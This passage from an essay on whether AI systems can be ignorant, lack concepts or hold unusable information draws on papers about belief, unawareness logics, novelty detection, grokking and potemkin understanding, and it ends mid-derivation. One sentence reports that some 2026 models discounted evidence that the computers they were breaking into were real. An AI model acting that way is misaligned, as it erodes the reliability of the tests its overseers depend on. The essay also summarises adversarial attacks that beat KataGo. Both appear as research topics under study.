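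"Could know" is vague. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguishes several senses of privation. A plant lacks eyes, though no plant would naturally have them. A mole lacks sight, though animals in general have it. A blind man lacks the sight that he himself would naturally have. If the plant's way of lacking were enough, the stone would count as ignorant too, so the argument works only with one of the stricter senses. Suppose a developer removes every text about a certain virus before training a language model, while other models of the same design, trained on the full collection, answer questions about the virus. The first model lacks something that models of its kind normally have, like the mole or the blind man. But it is ignorant only if what the other models have is knowledge, and that depends on whether AI systems can know or believe anything at all.

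Someone could also drop the restriction and accept that stones are ignorant. That is consistent, but "ignorant" then means only "lacks knowledge", and we learn nothing about a machine by being told it is ignorant.

The argument also barely applies to practical ignorance. If knowing how to do something is simply an ability, a chess program knows how to play chess without believing anything, and a calculator without a square-root function doesn't know how to take square roots. To extend the conclusion to skills, someone would have to show that knowing how is a kind of knowing facts, which some philosophers believe and Nottelmann disputes.

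### Indifference to truth

Flyvbjerg's *AI as Artificial Ignorance* (2025) supports the claim that AI systems cannot know, yet it uses the word "ignorance", which that argument would rule out. The paper reports that simple tests showed a wide gap between how companies promote AI and what it does. It attributes the gap to promoters who confuse today's text-generating AI with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. A separate analysis classes AI as bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. On this analysis, AI is more about persuasion than truth and so produces "faulty and ignorant results". The paper urges scepticism because AI lacks a concept of truth.

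Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshitting, as the University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* explains. A liar has to care about the truth enough to lead someone away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true so long as he makes the right impression. *The Polite Liar* (2025) collects several recent papers that accuse generative AI of bullshitting, including one by Sparrow and Flenady, who worry that universities adopting AI writing tools will reproduce this indifference to truth.

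A speaker can be indifferent to truth and still have beliefs. A politician who bullshits his way through an interview about fisheries knows his own name and the interviewer's, and probably something about fisheries. The accusation is about what governs his speech. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which proposes an index for measuring a model's indifference to truth, treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. Opponents of this view define a model's bullshit by its designers' intentions, because they think AI lacks beliefs in any meaningful sense. People can therefore accuse a model of bullshit whether or not they think it has beliefs.

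Lacking a *concept* of truth is more serious than not caring about truth, but it still doesn't rule out knowledge. A two-year-old probably has no concept of truth, yet she knows where the biscuits are. Flyvbjerg's tests don't rule out knowledge either, because false answers are at least as much evidence of false beliefs as of no beliefs. Indifference to truth would rule out knowledge only if knowing something required aiming at the truth, and some philosophers do define knowledge that way.

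### Chatbots that state the rules and break them

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) doubts that chatbots believe anything, because he takes believing to be a mental act of committing oneself to a proposition in the face of uncertainty, and he finds neither commitment nor uncertainty in a language model. But he grants that chatbots have knowledge in a pragmatic sense, much as a book contains knowledge. He draws here on Karl Popper, who distinguished the knowledge in people's minds from the knowledge in books, proofs and theories.

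Only half of this supports the claim that AI systems can neither know nor believe. The other half attributes knowledge to them, but it doesn't support calling them ignorant. A telephone directory that leaves out a number is incomplete, but nobody calls it ignorant. If a chatbot's knowledge is like the directory's, its gaps also make it incomplete rather than ignorant.

Broersen's main claim is that what chatbots state doesn't guide what they do. A chatbot correctly states every rule of chess when asked, including the obscure ones, and plays fairly well until it suddenly makes an illegal move. He contrasts this with older knowledge-based AI systems, which were designed so that different stored knowledge would produce different behaviour. To show that language models lack this link, he imagines training one on texts that misstate the rules of chess but record correctly played games. He argues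 that the model would learn both patterns, reciting one set of rules and playing by another, with no internal way to detect the conflict. He concludes that the disconnect is fundamental and that more training only hides it.

Broersen's contradictory model, which he imagined but didn't train, shows that training a model to predict text doesn't guarantee a link between what it states and how it behaves. A model trained on ordinary text, in which rules and games mostly agree, could still have that link. Training might well produce one set of internal features that serves both purposes, since that would predict the text with less to store. Finding out whether it did so in a given model would require examining that model's internals. The evidence from earlier experiments is mixed. Models' failures to reverse a learned fact fit Broersen's picture, but the models in *Connecting the Dots* could invert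 the functions they had learned.

### Belief as what a state does

Many philosophers would reject Broersen's account of belief, which requires an act of commitment to a proposition. Hardly anyone has performed such an act for the proposition that they are under fifty feet tall. If Peels is right that people believe it anyway, belief doesn't require the act, and a machine's inability to perform one does little to show that it can't have beliefs.

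The main alternative is to define a belief by what it does. On a functional account, someone who believes that it is raining is in a state that rain, or evidence of rain, normally causes, and that leads her to take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry. What the state consists of doesn't matter. Dispositional accounts similarly define a belief by what the believer tends to do or feel when the subject comes up. Under Daniel Dennett's related "intentional stance", an observer is entitled to attribute beliefs to a system when doing so picks out real patterns in its behaviour. Broersen himself cites Dennett in support of attributing knowledge to AI.

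Not all of these accounts count machines as believers. Peels quotes the philosopher Jonathan Cohen, for whom believing p is a disposition "normally to feel it true that p". If a language model feels nothing, it believes nothing in Cohen's sense, however well it behaves. If belief requires only the right behaviour and the right causes, experiments can test whether a model has it. Broersen's chess player is then useful evidence about one model's beliefs, because a system that recites the rule about castling and then castles illegally has at best a shaky belief in the rule. The same would be true of a person, and people who make such slips usually count as having forgotten or overlooked the rule.

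Defenders of machine knowledge can also drop some of the traditional conditions for knowledge. Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman, hold that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can justify it. A dog, for example, can know that its owner is at the door without being able to explain how it knows. On this account, a model might know the facts it reliably gets right but not those it gets right only occasionally.

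### One model, one fact, five definitions

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) takes five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and turns each into a condition that a language model could meet or fail. It first defines a model as believing p if the model assigns p high confidence compared with the alternatives. To believe that Berlin is the capital of Germany, for example, a model must give "Berlin" higher confidence than other cities. Giving the sentence a fair probability isn't enough, because models do that for almost any grammatical sentence.

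They illustrated the definitions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, and the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model stated that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The table gives the result and how the people they surveyed rated an informal version of each definition.

| Knowledge is ... | Condition for a model | Does Llama-3 know that platypuses are mammals? | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
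|---|---|---|---|---|
| true belief, within a coherent system of beliefs | confident in p and in everything that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it | no | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| justified true belief | confident, and some reasoning or source supports p | yes | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| a basic notion that has no definition | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | not tested | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
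| true belief arising from intellectual virtue | confident, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | not tested | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| belief that leads to correct predictions | confident in p and probably in its relevant consequences | yes | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Requiring coherence with everything else is too strict to separate machines from people. Every truth has infinitely many logical consequences, and no person believes them all. Many people would also agree that mammals don't lay eggs, even though they know that platypuses do. The survey question was only about true belief, not coherence, so the 49% of philosophers who disagreed were not objecting to the coherence requirement.

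Flyvbjerg's complaint would matter under the virtue definition. If knowledge requires a motive of truthfulness, then a system with no concern for truth has no knowledge, however many correct answers it gives. A majority of both groups liked that definition, but Fierro and colleagues call it an open question how anyone could identify acts of intellectual virtue in a language model. They suggest, among other things, checking whether a model's internal activity differs between reliable and unreliable training text.

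### What the respondents thought

The survey went out through mailing lists in philosophy and computer science and through personal contacts. Answering was voluntary and took about five minutes. Of the 105 people who replied, about half called themselves philosophers and 36% computer scientists. They read a short story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated statements about when someone knows this, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the percentages above, ratings of 4 or 5 count as agreement and 1 or 2 as disagreement. The general questions came last.

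| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Can non-human entities know? | 22% no | 7% no |
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Can language models have knowledge in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

Most of the other respondents to the questions about language models were undecided, or said that the question was unclear or had no true answer. The sample included about 38 computer scientists, so one person's answer shifts that group's figures by more than two percentage points. People who answer an emailed survey about machine knowledge may not be typical of their fields. The term "non-human entities" was deliberately ambiguous and could include animals. The respondents were judging the models of 2024.

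Even so, the figures are relevant to the argument that machines can't be ignorant. That argument depends on the claim that AI systems *cannot* know, and only a third of the philosophers and a fifth of the computer scientists held that about language models. Many philosophers evidently think that present models don't know anything but that later ones might. They can't use the argument as it stands, because "ignorant" describes something that doesn't know but could.

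### A language model under each definition

Suppose a user asks a language model what year a small town's first mayor took office, and the correct answer is 1912. Assume for the sake of argument that the model can have beliefs in the thin sense that Fierro and colleagues use.

If the model answers "1908" with high confidence, it is ignorant on both the Standard View and the New View, and its ignorance is of the disbelieving form. If it spreads its confidence thinly over twenty different years, it has no belief on the subject. Both views still count it as ignorant, though none of Peels's six forms quite fits. A person who suspends judgement has weighed the question, whereas the model may only have computed roughly equal probabilities.

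If the model confidently and correctly answers "1912" only because that year is common in texts about mayors, it is ignorant on the Standard View but not on the New View. Anyone relying on the model should use the Standard View here, because the same habit will give the wrong year for the next town. Researchers already try to exclude such cases. Fierro and colleagues describe work by Biran and colleagues that discards a fact if the model can still predict it without a crucial part of the question. Piedrahita's test for epistemic access serves the same purpose by checking whether the way the believer arrived at the answer explains why it is true.

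The problem of unconsidered truths arises for a model that learned the year in training but has never been asked about it. If believing something requires having considered it at some time, the model is ignorant of nearly everything it could tell a user. That is hard to accept, so anyone who attributes beliefs to models at all will probably want a dispositional account, on which it is enough that the model would give the right answer. But System D answered in one direction and failed in the other. Reports of belief and ignorance assume that a subject either believes a given proposition or doesn't, and a model whose answer depends on the direction of the question doesn't clearly fit either description. Such a failure would be a lapse of memory in a person, but in some models it was the regular result of training.

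The Normative View requires a failure of inquiry as well, and a model's failure to inquire may not be its own.

### Whether a system can be at fault

A language model without tools has only its parameters and its context. If the year of the mayor's election is in neither and can't be inferred from them, the model has no way to find it. On the Normative View, the model is then not ignorant of the year, even if its answer is wrong. But if a model connected to a search engine makes up a year when one search would have found the right one, it has skipped an inquiry it could have made. A system can also fail to use evidence it already has. According to Anthropic, some of its models in 2026 discounted signs that the computers they were breaking into were real.

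"Fault" can mean a defect or something that deserves blame. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire is faulty, but nobody blames it. Engineers can set a similar standard for a model by specifying when it must search and counting how often it fails to. If such a defect counts as what Pritchard calls an "intellectual failing", a model with a search engine can be ignorant.

For Peels, as his reviewer explains, ignorance is blameworthy only when it results from *knowingly* violating an obligation to do things that would influence one's beliefs, such as checking a source. The reviewer considers this a very high bar even for people, and expects researchers who study prejudice and implicit bias to object to it. To be blameworthy on this view, a model would have to know that it ought to search and that it wasn't doing so. Whether a machine can be blamed for its ignorance therefore depends partly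 on the disputed question of whether it can know anything.

### Doing without the word

An engineer could stay out of this debate and never call a system ignorant. She could still check whether the mayor's year appears anywhere in the training text or the context, and whether rewording the question gets the model to produce it. She could also check whether the model's confidence drops when it is wrong, and whether it uses a search engine when it has one. Experiments can answer each of these questions, and the answers don't depend on what belief is, so someone who thinks models are only elaborate directories should predict the same results as someone who thinks they have minds.

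Calling someone ignorant implies that they ought to have known. A doctor can be called ignorant of a drug's side effects, but nobody calls her ignorant for not knowing the number of tiles on the pharmacy floor. Anyone who calls a model ignorant has to replace that expectation with something else, and a written requirement can replace it. If a hospital lists 200 drugs whose maximum doses its chatbot must give correctly, the chatbot fails the requirement when it doesn't know one of those doses, but not when it doesn't know a mayor's name.

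Excuses are harder to apply to a machine, because only something that can be blamed needs an excuse. The people who build and sell the system can be blamed, and they can be ignorant on any of the three definitions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ignorance* (2017) lists three effects that ignorance can have in law: it can mean that no crime took place, excuse someone who did commit one, or itself make a person culpable. Peels's barn example shows that whether ignorance excuses someone, and how far, depends on the kind of ignorance. A company that tested its medical chatbot carefully and wrongly concluded that it gave correct doses for children is like the director who believed the barn was an ordinary one. A company that never settled the question and released the chatbot anyway is like the director who suspended judgement and sent in the bulldozers, and on Peels's account it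 has only part of an excuse.

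## Lacking a concept

William III, who ruled England from 1689 to 1702, could wonder whether England would avoid war with France, but not whether it would avoid nuclear war with France, because he had no concept of a nuclear weapon. The example comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. A good spy in Paris could have helped William with the first question, but nothing a spy could observe would have helped him with the second. Peels would class this as complete ignorance. System B, which received both bits but couldn't represent "both at once", was in a similar position.

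### A logic with two ways to be ignorant

Kubyshkina and Petrolo use William to show a gap in the usual logic of knowledge. Let p be "England can avoid war with France" and q be "England can avoid nuclear war with France", and suppose that William knows p. The statement "p, and either q or not q" is true in exactly the situations in which p is true, because its second half is always true. If a theory describes a person's knowledge only by the situations that his information leaves open, it cannot distinguish the two statements. It therefore implies that William also knows the longer one, even though he could never have formed it.

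Their logic therefore gives each statement a topic as well as a set of situations in which it is true. The topic of a compound statement combines the topics of its parts. Let G be everything whose topic the agent grasps. An agent is ignorant whether a statement is true if and only if

- the statement's topic lies at least partly outside G, or
- the agent's information leaves open one situation in which the statement is true and another in which it is false.

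System A meets the second condition, because both answers remain open until someone records its second bit. William meets the first condition. Information that only rules out situations can't help him, because it adds nothing to G.

The model of William has just two situations, and p and q are true in both. G contains the topic of p but not that of q. William isn't ignorant of p, because he grasps it and his information settles it. He is ignorant of q and of the longer statement, although neither is false in any situation left open to him.

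Kubyshkina and Petrolo treat mistaken belief differently. Someone who wrongly denies that Rome is the capital of Italy must grasp what she is denying, so a person who lacks the concept can't be ignorant in this way. William, for example, had no false beliefs about nuclear war. A machine, however, can be wrong without having the concept. Like the cat-and-dog program shown a horse, System B always gives one of its possible answers, and it gets (1,1) wrong where a person without the concept would have no opinion.

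However, System B doesn't fit the logic perfectly. In this logic, anyone who grasps two topics also grasps every combination of them, so an agent that grasps each bit also grasps "both at once". The person building the model also has to decide what goes into G. The logic can be used to work out what follows from lacking a concept, but not to find out which concepts a given person or machine lacks.

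### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists met the same problem in the study of contracts, because a contract can't provide for an event that neither party has thought of. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of someone having a house built who never considers that city regulations might forbid the driveway. He doesn't know about the regulations, and doesn't know that he doesn't know. The trial investigators who never thought of severity were unaware in the same way. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes this state as a lack of conception, not of information.

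The standard economic model of uncertainty starts with a set Ω of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. An event E is a set of states. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has happened, U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E, and ¬E is the set of all states outside E. Several economists had hoped to express unawareness in this model by letting agents draw too few conclusions from what they observe. Dekel and colleagues test this idea on a story about Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson, who lives with a dog that barks at human intruders and a cat that howls at intruding dogs.

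| State | What Watson hears | States he considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| a: a human intruder | the dog barks | a |
| b: a canine intruder | the cat howls | b |
| c: no intruder | nothing | a, b and c |

Holmes would infer from the silence that nobody came, but Watson infers nothing. Watson knows an event if it holds in every state he considers possible. In state c he therefore doesn't know whether there was a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because for all he can tell the state is a, in which he would know. He seems unaware of a human intruder, but the model also makes him aware of that unawareness. The event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is state c, and in every state he knows that he doesn't know c to be the case, so he has some knowledge about c and is therefore aware of it.

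To rule out such results, Dekel and colleagues require three things of unawareness:

- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). Someone who is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- **KU introspection:** K(U(E)) = ∅. Nobody ever knows that she is unaware of the specific event E, though she may well know that there are things she is unaware of.
- **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). Someone who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it.

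Standard models add a condition called necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that the agent always knows whatever is true in every state. She knows every tautology, in other words. With these four conditions the proof takes one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

The first step uses AU introspection, and the second applies plausibility to the event U(E). The third uses KU introspection, by which the agent never knows that she is unaware of E, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω. By necessitation she always knows Ω, so the set of states in which she doesn't know it is empty. U(E) is contained in that set, so the agent is never unaware of any event.

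Dropping necessitation doesn't help much. If a model requires only that anyone who knows an event also knows whatever follows from it, then a person who is unaware of one thing knows nothing at all. Dekel and colleagues proved a similar result from a weaker condition, that a person who is aware of something knows the obvious truths about it, such as that it either happened or didn't. Under that condition, anyone unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

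Two later papers dispute how much this proves. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) separates three notions of awareness and argues that the standard model can handle two of them. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that necessitation can't count against the model, because any agent who is unaware of something violates it, and he proposes a revised condition. Dekel and colleagues had already found a three-state model without necessitation in which the agent is unaware of some events but knows others. In one of its states, though, she is aware of a possibility and doesn't know that it is either true or false. Any standard model that keeps their three requirements and allows real unawareness will have some oddity of this kind, so the dispute is partly about which oddities are acceptable.

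Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the use of the same states as both the economist's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If the agent has never thought of regulations, her descriptions should not mention them. The standard model also treats two statements as the same if they are true in the same states, and this assumption implies that William has thoughts about nuclear war.

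### A smaller world for each person

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single set of states with several, some with a richer vocabulary than others. Schipper illustrates this with a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, and a buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the possibility the other is aware of.

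The model has four sets of states. One describes both the lawsuit and the innovation, one only the lawsuit, one only the innovation, and one neither. The true state is in the set that describes both, but the owner's possibilities are always in the set that describes only the lawsuit. They include a state with a lawsuit and a state without one. The model represents his missing concept by leaving the innovation out of his states, and his missing information by leaving both states possible. From his point of view, the buyer's possibilities are in the set that describes neither, because he thinks she is unaware of the lawsuit and he can't imagine her thinking about an innovation he has never thought of himself. He believes a share is worth $80 or $100, and she believes it is worth $100 or $120, so at a price of $100 both expect at worst to break even.

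The impossibility proof fails because "there is a lawsuit or there isn't" is now true only in states whose vocabulary includes lawsuits. The buyer can fail to know that statement and still know many other things.

An older approach, by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, uses a single set of states and lists the statements that each person has in mind. Schipper objects that this gives people implicit knowledge that is hard to make sense of, as if Isaac Newton knew the theory of relativity but was unaware of it. Kubyshkina and Petrolo's logic has the same feature, since q is true in every situation open to William. This is harmless if the situations are only the modeller's, but it would be misleading as a description of William's thinking.

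### Does the line move with the question?

A woman who doesn't know the hair colour of a colleague's spouse may say "I don't know the colour" or "I don't know whether your spouse has hair". With the first she reports an unknown value, while with the second she seems to question the assumption that the spouse has hair. But if someone asks her "Does the spouse have hair?", her not knowing is an ordinary unknown value. The colleague might not have a spouse either. The line between an unknown value and a missing concept can therefore seem to depend only on the question.

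Every gap in this example is an unknown value. The woman has the concepts of spouses, hair and colours, and could list the possible answers to each question. The questions differ in how much they presuppose. A form with a box for hair colour and no option for baldness leaves out a possibility, but the person filling it in still has the concept of baldness. Schipper describes models by Li that define awareness by the questions a person has in mind, since someone with no conception of a thing can't ask about it. By that standard the woman is aware of all three matters, and William is unaware of nuclear war.

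Dekel and colleagues say that a doctor fifty years before their paper was unaware of the possibility of AIDS, meaning that she had not foreseen such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know. The question would have ended her unawareness and left her with an ordinary lack of information, because she already had concepts of disease and infection to build on. Unawareness covers both her case and William's, but only William lacked the means to represent the possibility.

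Whether a machine lacks a concept depends on the task. System B can compute "or" from its two bits, so it lacks nothing for that task, but it does lack a concept for XOR. For a given system and task, the answer doesn't depend on wording, because more values of the kind the system already accepts either would let it reach the right answer or would not.

### New objects with no category

An image classifier has no category for a kind of object it wasn't trained on. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) asked how such networks can still flag these objects as new. A network turns a picture into a list of numbers called activations, most of which measure how strongly some learned pattern appears. For each known category, it multiplies the activations by weights and adds the results to get a score. One of the best methods at the time treated an object as new if its highest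 score was low. Dietterich and Guyer proposed that this works because familiar features are absent, not because the network detects new ones.

In one test, a network trained on six categories of small photographs was shown pictures from four others. Pictures from known categories raised about ten activations above a certain threshold, and pictures from unknown ones raised only about six. The highest-score method detected unknown pictures better than a method that measures how far a picture's activations lie from those of each known category, with a rating of 0.88 against 0.60. The rating is the chance that a method gives a random unknown picture a higher novelty score than a random known one, so guessing would get 0.5.

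Distance works well when a person has chosen the right measurements. In a famous table of iris flowers, the species *setosa* stands out from the other two because its petals are much shorter and someone chose to measure petals. Training a network on only the other two species would not particularly encourage it to learn about petal length.

Dietterich and Guyer also blurred the objects in pictures of known categories and compared them with clear pictures of unknown ones. The highest-score method fell from 0.67 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. A blurred familiar object gets about the same low score as an object for which the network has no category, so an engineer can't tell from the score alone whether the network lacks input or a concept. Dietterich and Guyer also expect a picture containing both a familiar and an unknown object to pass as familiar, because the familiar one activates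 all the usual features.

Training on 80 additional categories raised the score on another set of pictures from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the new objects still produced weaker activations than the known ones. Dietterich and Guyer compare the networks to kittens that, in a 1970 experiment, saw only vertical or only horizontal stripes in their early months and afterwards could hardly see lines in the other direction.

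They thought the limitation was inherent in learning features from data without the new categories. Later work suggests it is less absolute. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) confirms that methods relying only on familiar features miss objects that differ in truly new ways, but reports fewer misses when a method also looks for parts of the picture that the known features don't explain. In *COSTARR* (2025), Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues argue that small weights in the network suppress features that would help separate known from unknown objects. Recovering that information improved detection across several kinds of network. To that extent, the networks already held relevant information that the scoring step discarded.

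### Losing at Go with the whole board in view

In the board game Go, both players see the entire board, so missing input can't be the cause of a program's bad move. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid. As *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) explains, stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the group is removed from the board.

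Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest public Go program and far better than any human, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. Their attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 continuations per move, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million, which can take over an hour per move. The attacker is not good at Go and loses to amateurs. For most of a game KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. One member of the team, a strong player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

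If KataGo had merely lacked examples of ring-shaped groups, adding them should have solved the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this and two other remedies in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training | The original attacker stopped winning, but a retrained one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which examined 65,536 continuations per move. |
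| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | The defender usually beat earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with under 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 continuations but only 4% at 4,096. |
| A transformer in place of the usual type of network | The new program lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker, even when it examined 65,536 continuations per move. |

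The successful attacks were mostly new versions of the ring. People find these versions about equally easy to defend against, and a novice can learn to do so from a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn".

This is good evidence for a missing concept, with some qualifications. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which closed a ring in one of them, and found that a few groups of units deep inside KataGo responded very differently to the two. So the network did represent something about rings, but not in a form that gave correct estimates for rings in general. Looking further ahead also helped, since the rules of capture apply to rings as to any other group, and a long enough search will reach the capture. Because training against any one fixed attack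 took little compute, Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might produce a secure program. They ruled out the usual network type as the cause of the weakness and suspect self-play, in which a program trains by playing against itself.

### Finding the rule with no new data

Networks sometimes acquire a missing concept by training for longer on the same examples. In 2022 a group at OpenAI trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, with part of each table withheld. The networks quickly memorised the entries they saw and did badly on the rest. When training continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the entries they saw, accuracy on the withheld entries eventually rose to nearly 100%. In one case the network took under a thousand steps to memorise its entries and almost a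 million to get the others right. The group named this effect "grokking".

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the method one such network had learned for addition. It represented numbers as positions around circles and added them by combining angles. This method developed gradually while accuracy on the withheld entries was still poor, and accuracy jumped only when the network lost its memorised answers. The training procedure penalised large parameters, which probably favoured the compact method over memorisation.

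The network could work out the withheld entries from the ones it had, so it wasn't short of examples. At first it lacked a useful way of representing numbers. System B, whose design rules out XOR, could train forever without a similar improvement. So a trained network's failure doesn't show that its design excludes the concept. A researcher who stopped the OpenAI group's network after ten thousand steps could easily have concluded that it couldn't learn division.

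### Models that define a concept and misuse it

A language model can show signs of both having and lacking a concept in the same conversation. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to fill in a poem so that it followed the scheme, and then appeared to recognise that its own words didn't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme that clearly would be very unlikely to make this mistake.

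Mancoridis and colleagues explain why exams can test whether people understand a concept. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts every relevant example into valid (1) or invalid (0), with one correct interpretation f\*. People misunderstand a concept in only a few, regular ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions, called a keystone, that no person who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly. If a person's f agrees with f\* on the keystone, then f = f\*. This inference fails for a model that can misunderstand in ways no person does. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of legend, if it agrees with f\* on the keystone but not everywhere else.

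"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time both to produce an example that met set conditions and to edit an example correctly. They also misjudged whether an example fit the concept about 27% of the time (reported as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing).

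In another test, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then classified it in a separate query. On the same kind of scale, the average inconsistency was 0.22, ranging from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. A model with a wrong but stable concept of slant rhyme would classify its own wrong examples as correct, so inconsistency suggests that the model applies the concept differently from one query to the next.

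The case is weaker than the name "potemkin" implies. It assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, but plenty of students can define iambic pentameter and still misjudge a line of verse. The claim that people would not make the models' mistakes rests on selected examples rather than on people's scores on the same tasks. Some of the answers are also debatable, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. Requiring several correct classifications as well as a correct definition improved the models' later performance only modestly, which supports Mancoridis and colleagues. But a second automatic test, which also compares a model's answers with its own later grading, gave o3-mini a rate of 0.66. If both tests measured a model's grasp of concepts, o3-mini would probably not be so consistent on one and so inconsistent on the other.

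The models in that paper are from 2024 and early 2025, but gaps of this kind have not disappeared. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models that can identify a person's mental state can also use it to predict or judge what the person does. On one benchmark, a Llama model identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. On another, the gap was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better on the applied task, even though it sounds harder. The gap could also be partly closed, which suggests that the models had more of the concept than their first answers showed.

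### What behaviour would show that a system has a concept

A correct definition doesn't show that a system has a concept, and neither does a high score on cases like those in training, since KataGo had an excellent record on ordinary groups. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes understanding as having a mental model that preserves enough of a subject's structure to support prediction, explanation and reasoning about what would happen if things were different. A person can get full marks in an exam without understanding the subject. The paper also says that reliable competence can have other sources, so even a long run of good answers doesn't prove that a system has such a model.

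Better tests for a concept change either the relevant distinction alone or everything except that distinction. In Go, removing one stone can break a ring, and a player who understands rings will revise his judgement of the position. He will also recognise a ring that is longer, elsewhere on the board, or around a different group. KataGo's defended versions had learned to handle earlier rings through extra training, but they failed on the altered ones. For a rhyme scheme, a tester could change one word at the end of a line and ask the model whether the poem still fits the scheme, then try the same change in poems on unrelated subjects. A model that relied on a surface cue would probably fail one of the two kinds of test.

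Even then, the result will usually be a matter of degree. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) reports scores on grid puzzles, each based on a simple spatial concept. Gemma4-31B scored 80% on puzzles about centres and 61% on puzzles about filled and unfilled shapes. On the centre puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B scored 83%, while Qwen3-32B, an older model of similar size, scored 25%. Neither 25% nor 83% settles whether a model has the concept of a centre, and some errors may come from misreading the grid or miscopying the answer. A tester who needs a yes or no has to decide how many failures, and what kinds, are acceptable for her purpose.

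## Holding information without being able to use it

System B, the single-layer classifier in the two-bit example, receives both bits, which together determine the answer. By the standard measure of information, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, B's input is as informative as possible about the answer. But Shannon's measure doesn't depend on which system uses the input. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that does in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*.

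### Information for a given class of rules

Their measure applies to rules that answer with probabilities, such as "1 with probability 0.8". Log loss scores such a rule by the probability p it gave to the correct answer, and the loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 0 bits if the rule gave the correct answer a probability of 1, 1 bit if it gave a half, and 2 bits if it gave a quarter.

Let V be a hypothesis class of such rules. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any rule in V can reach when it sees no input, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach when it sees X. The usable information that X gives V about Y is the difference:

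I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues put one condition on V, which they call "optional ignorance". V must always include the option of ignoring the input, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon mutual information.

Logistic regression, a close relative of System B, is a convenient class to try on XOR. It computes a score s = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 and gives the answer 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Without input, the best it can do is to say one half every time, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. With input, the four rows get these scores:

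- (0,0) gets b, and (1,1) gets b + w1 + w2. The right answer to both is 0.
- (0,1) gets b + w2, and (1,0) gets b + w1. The right answer to both is 1.

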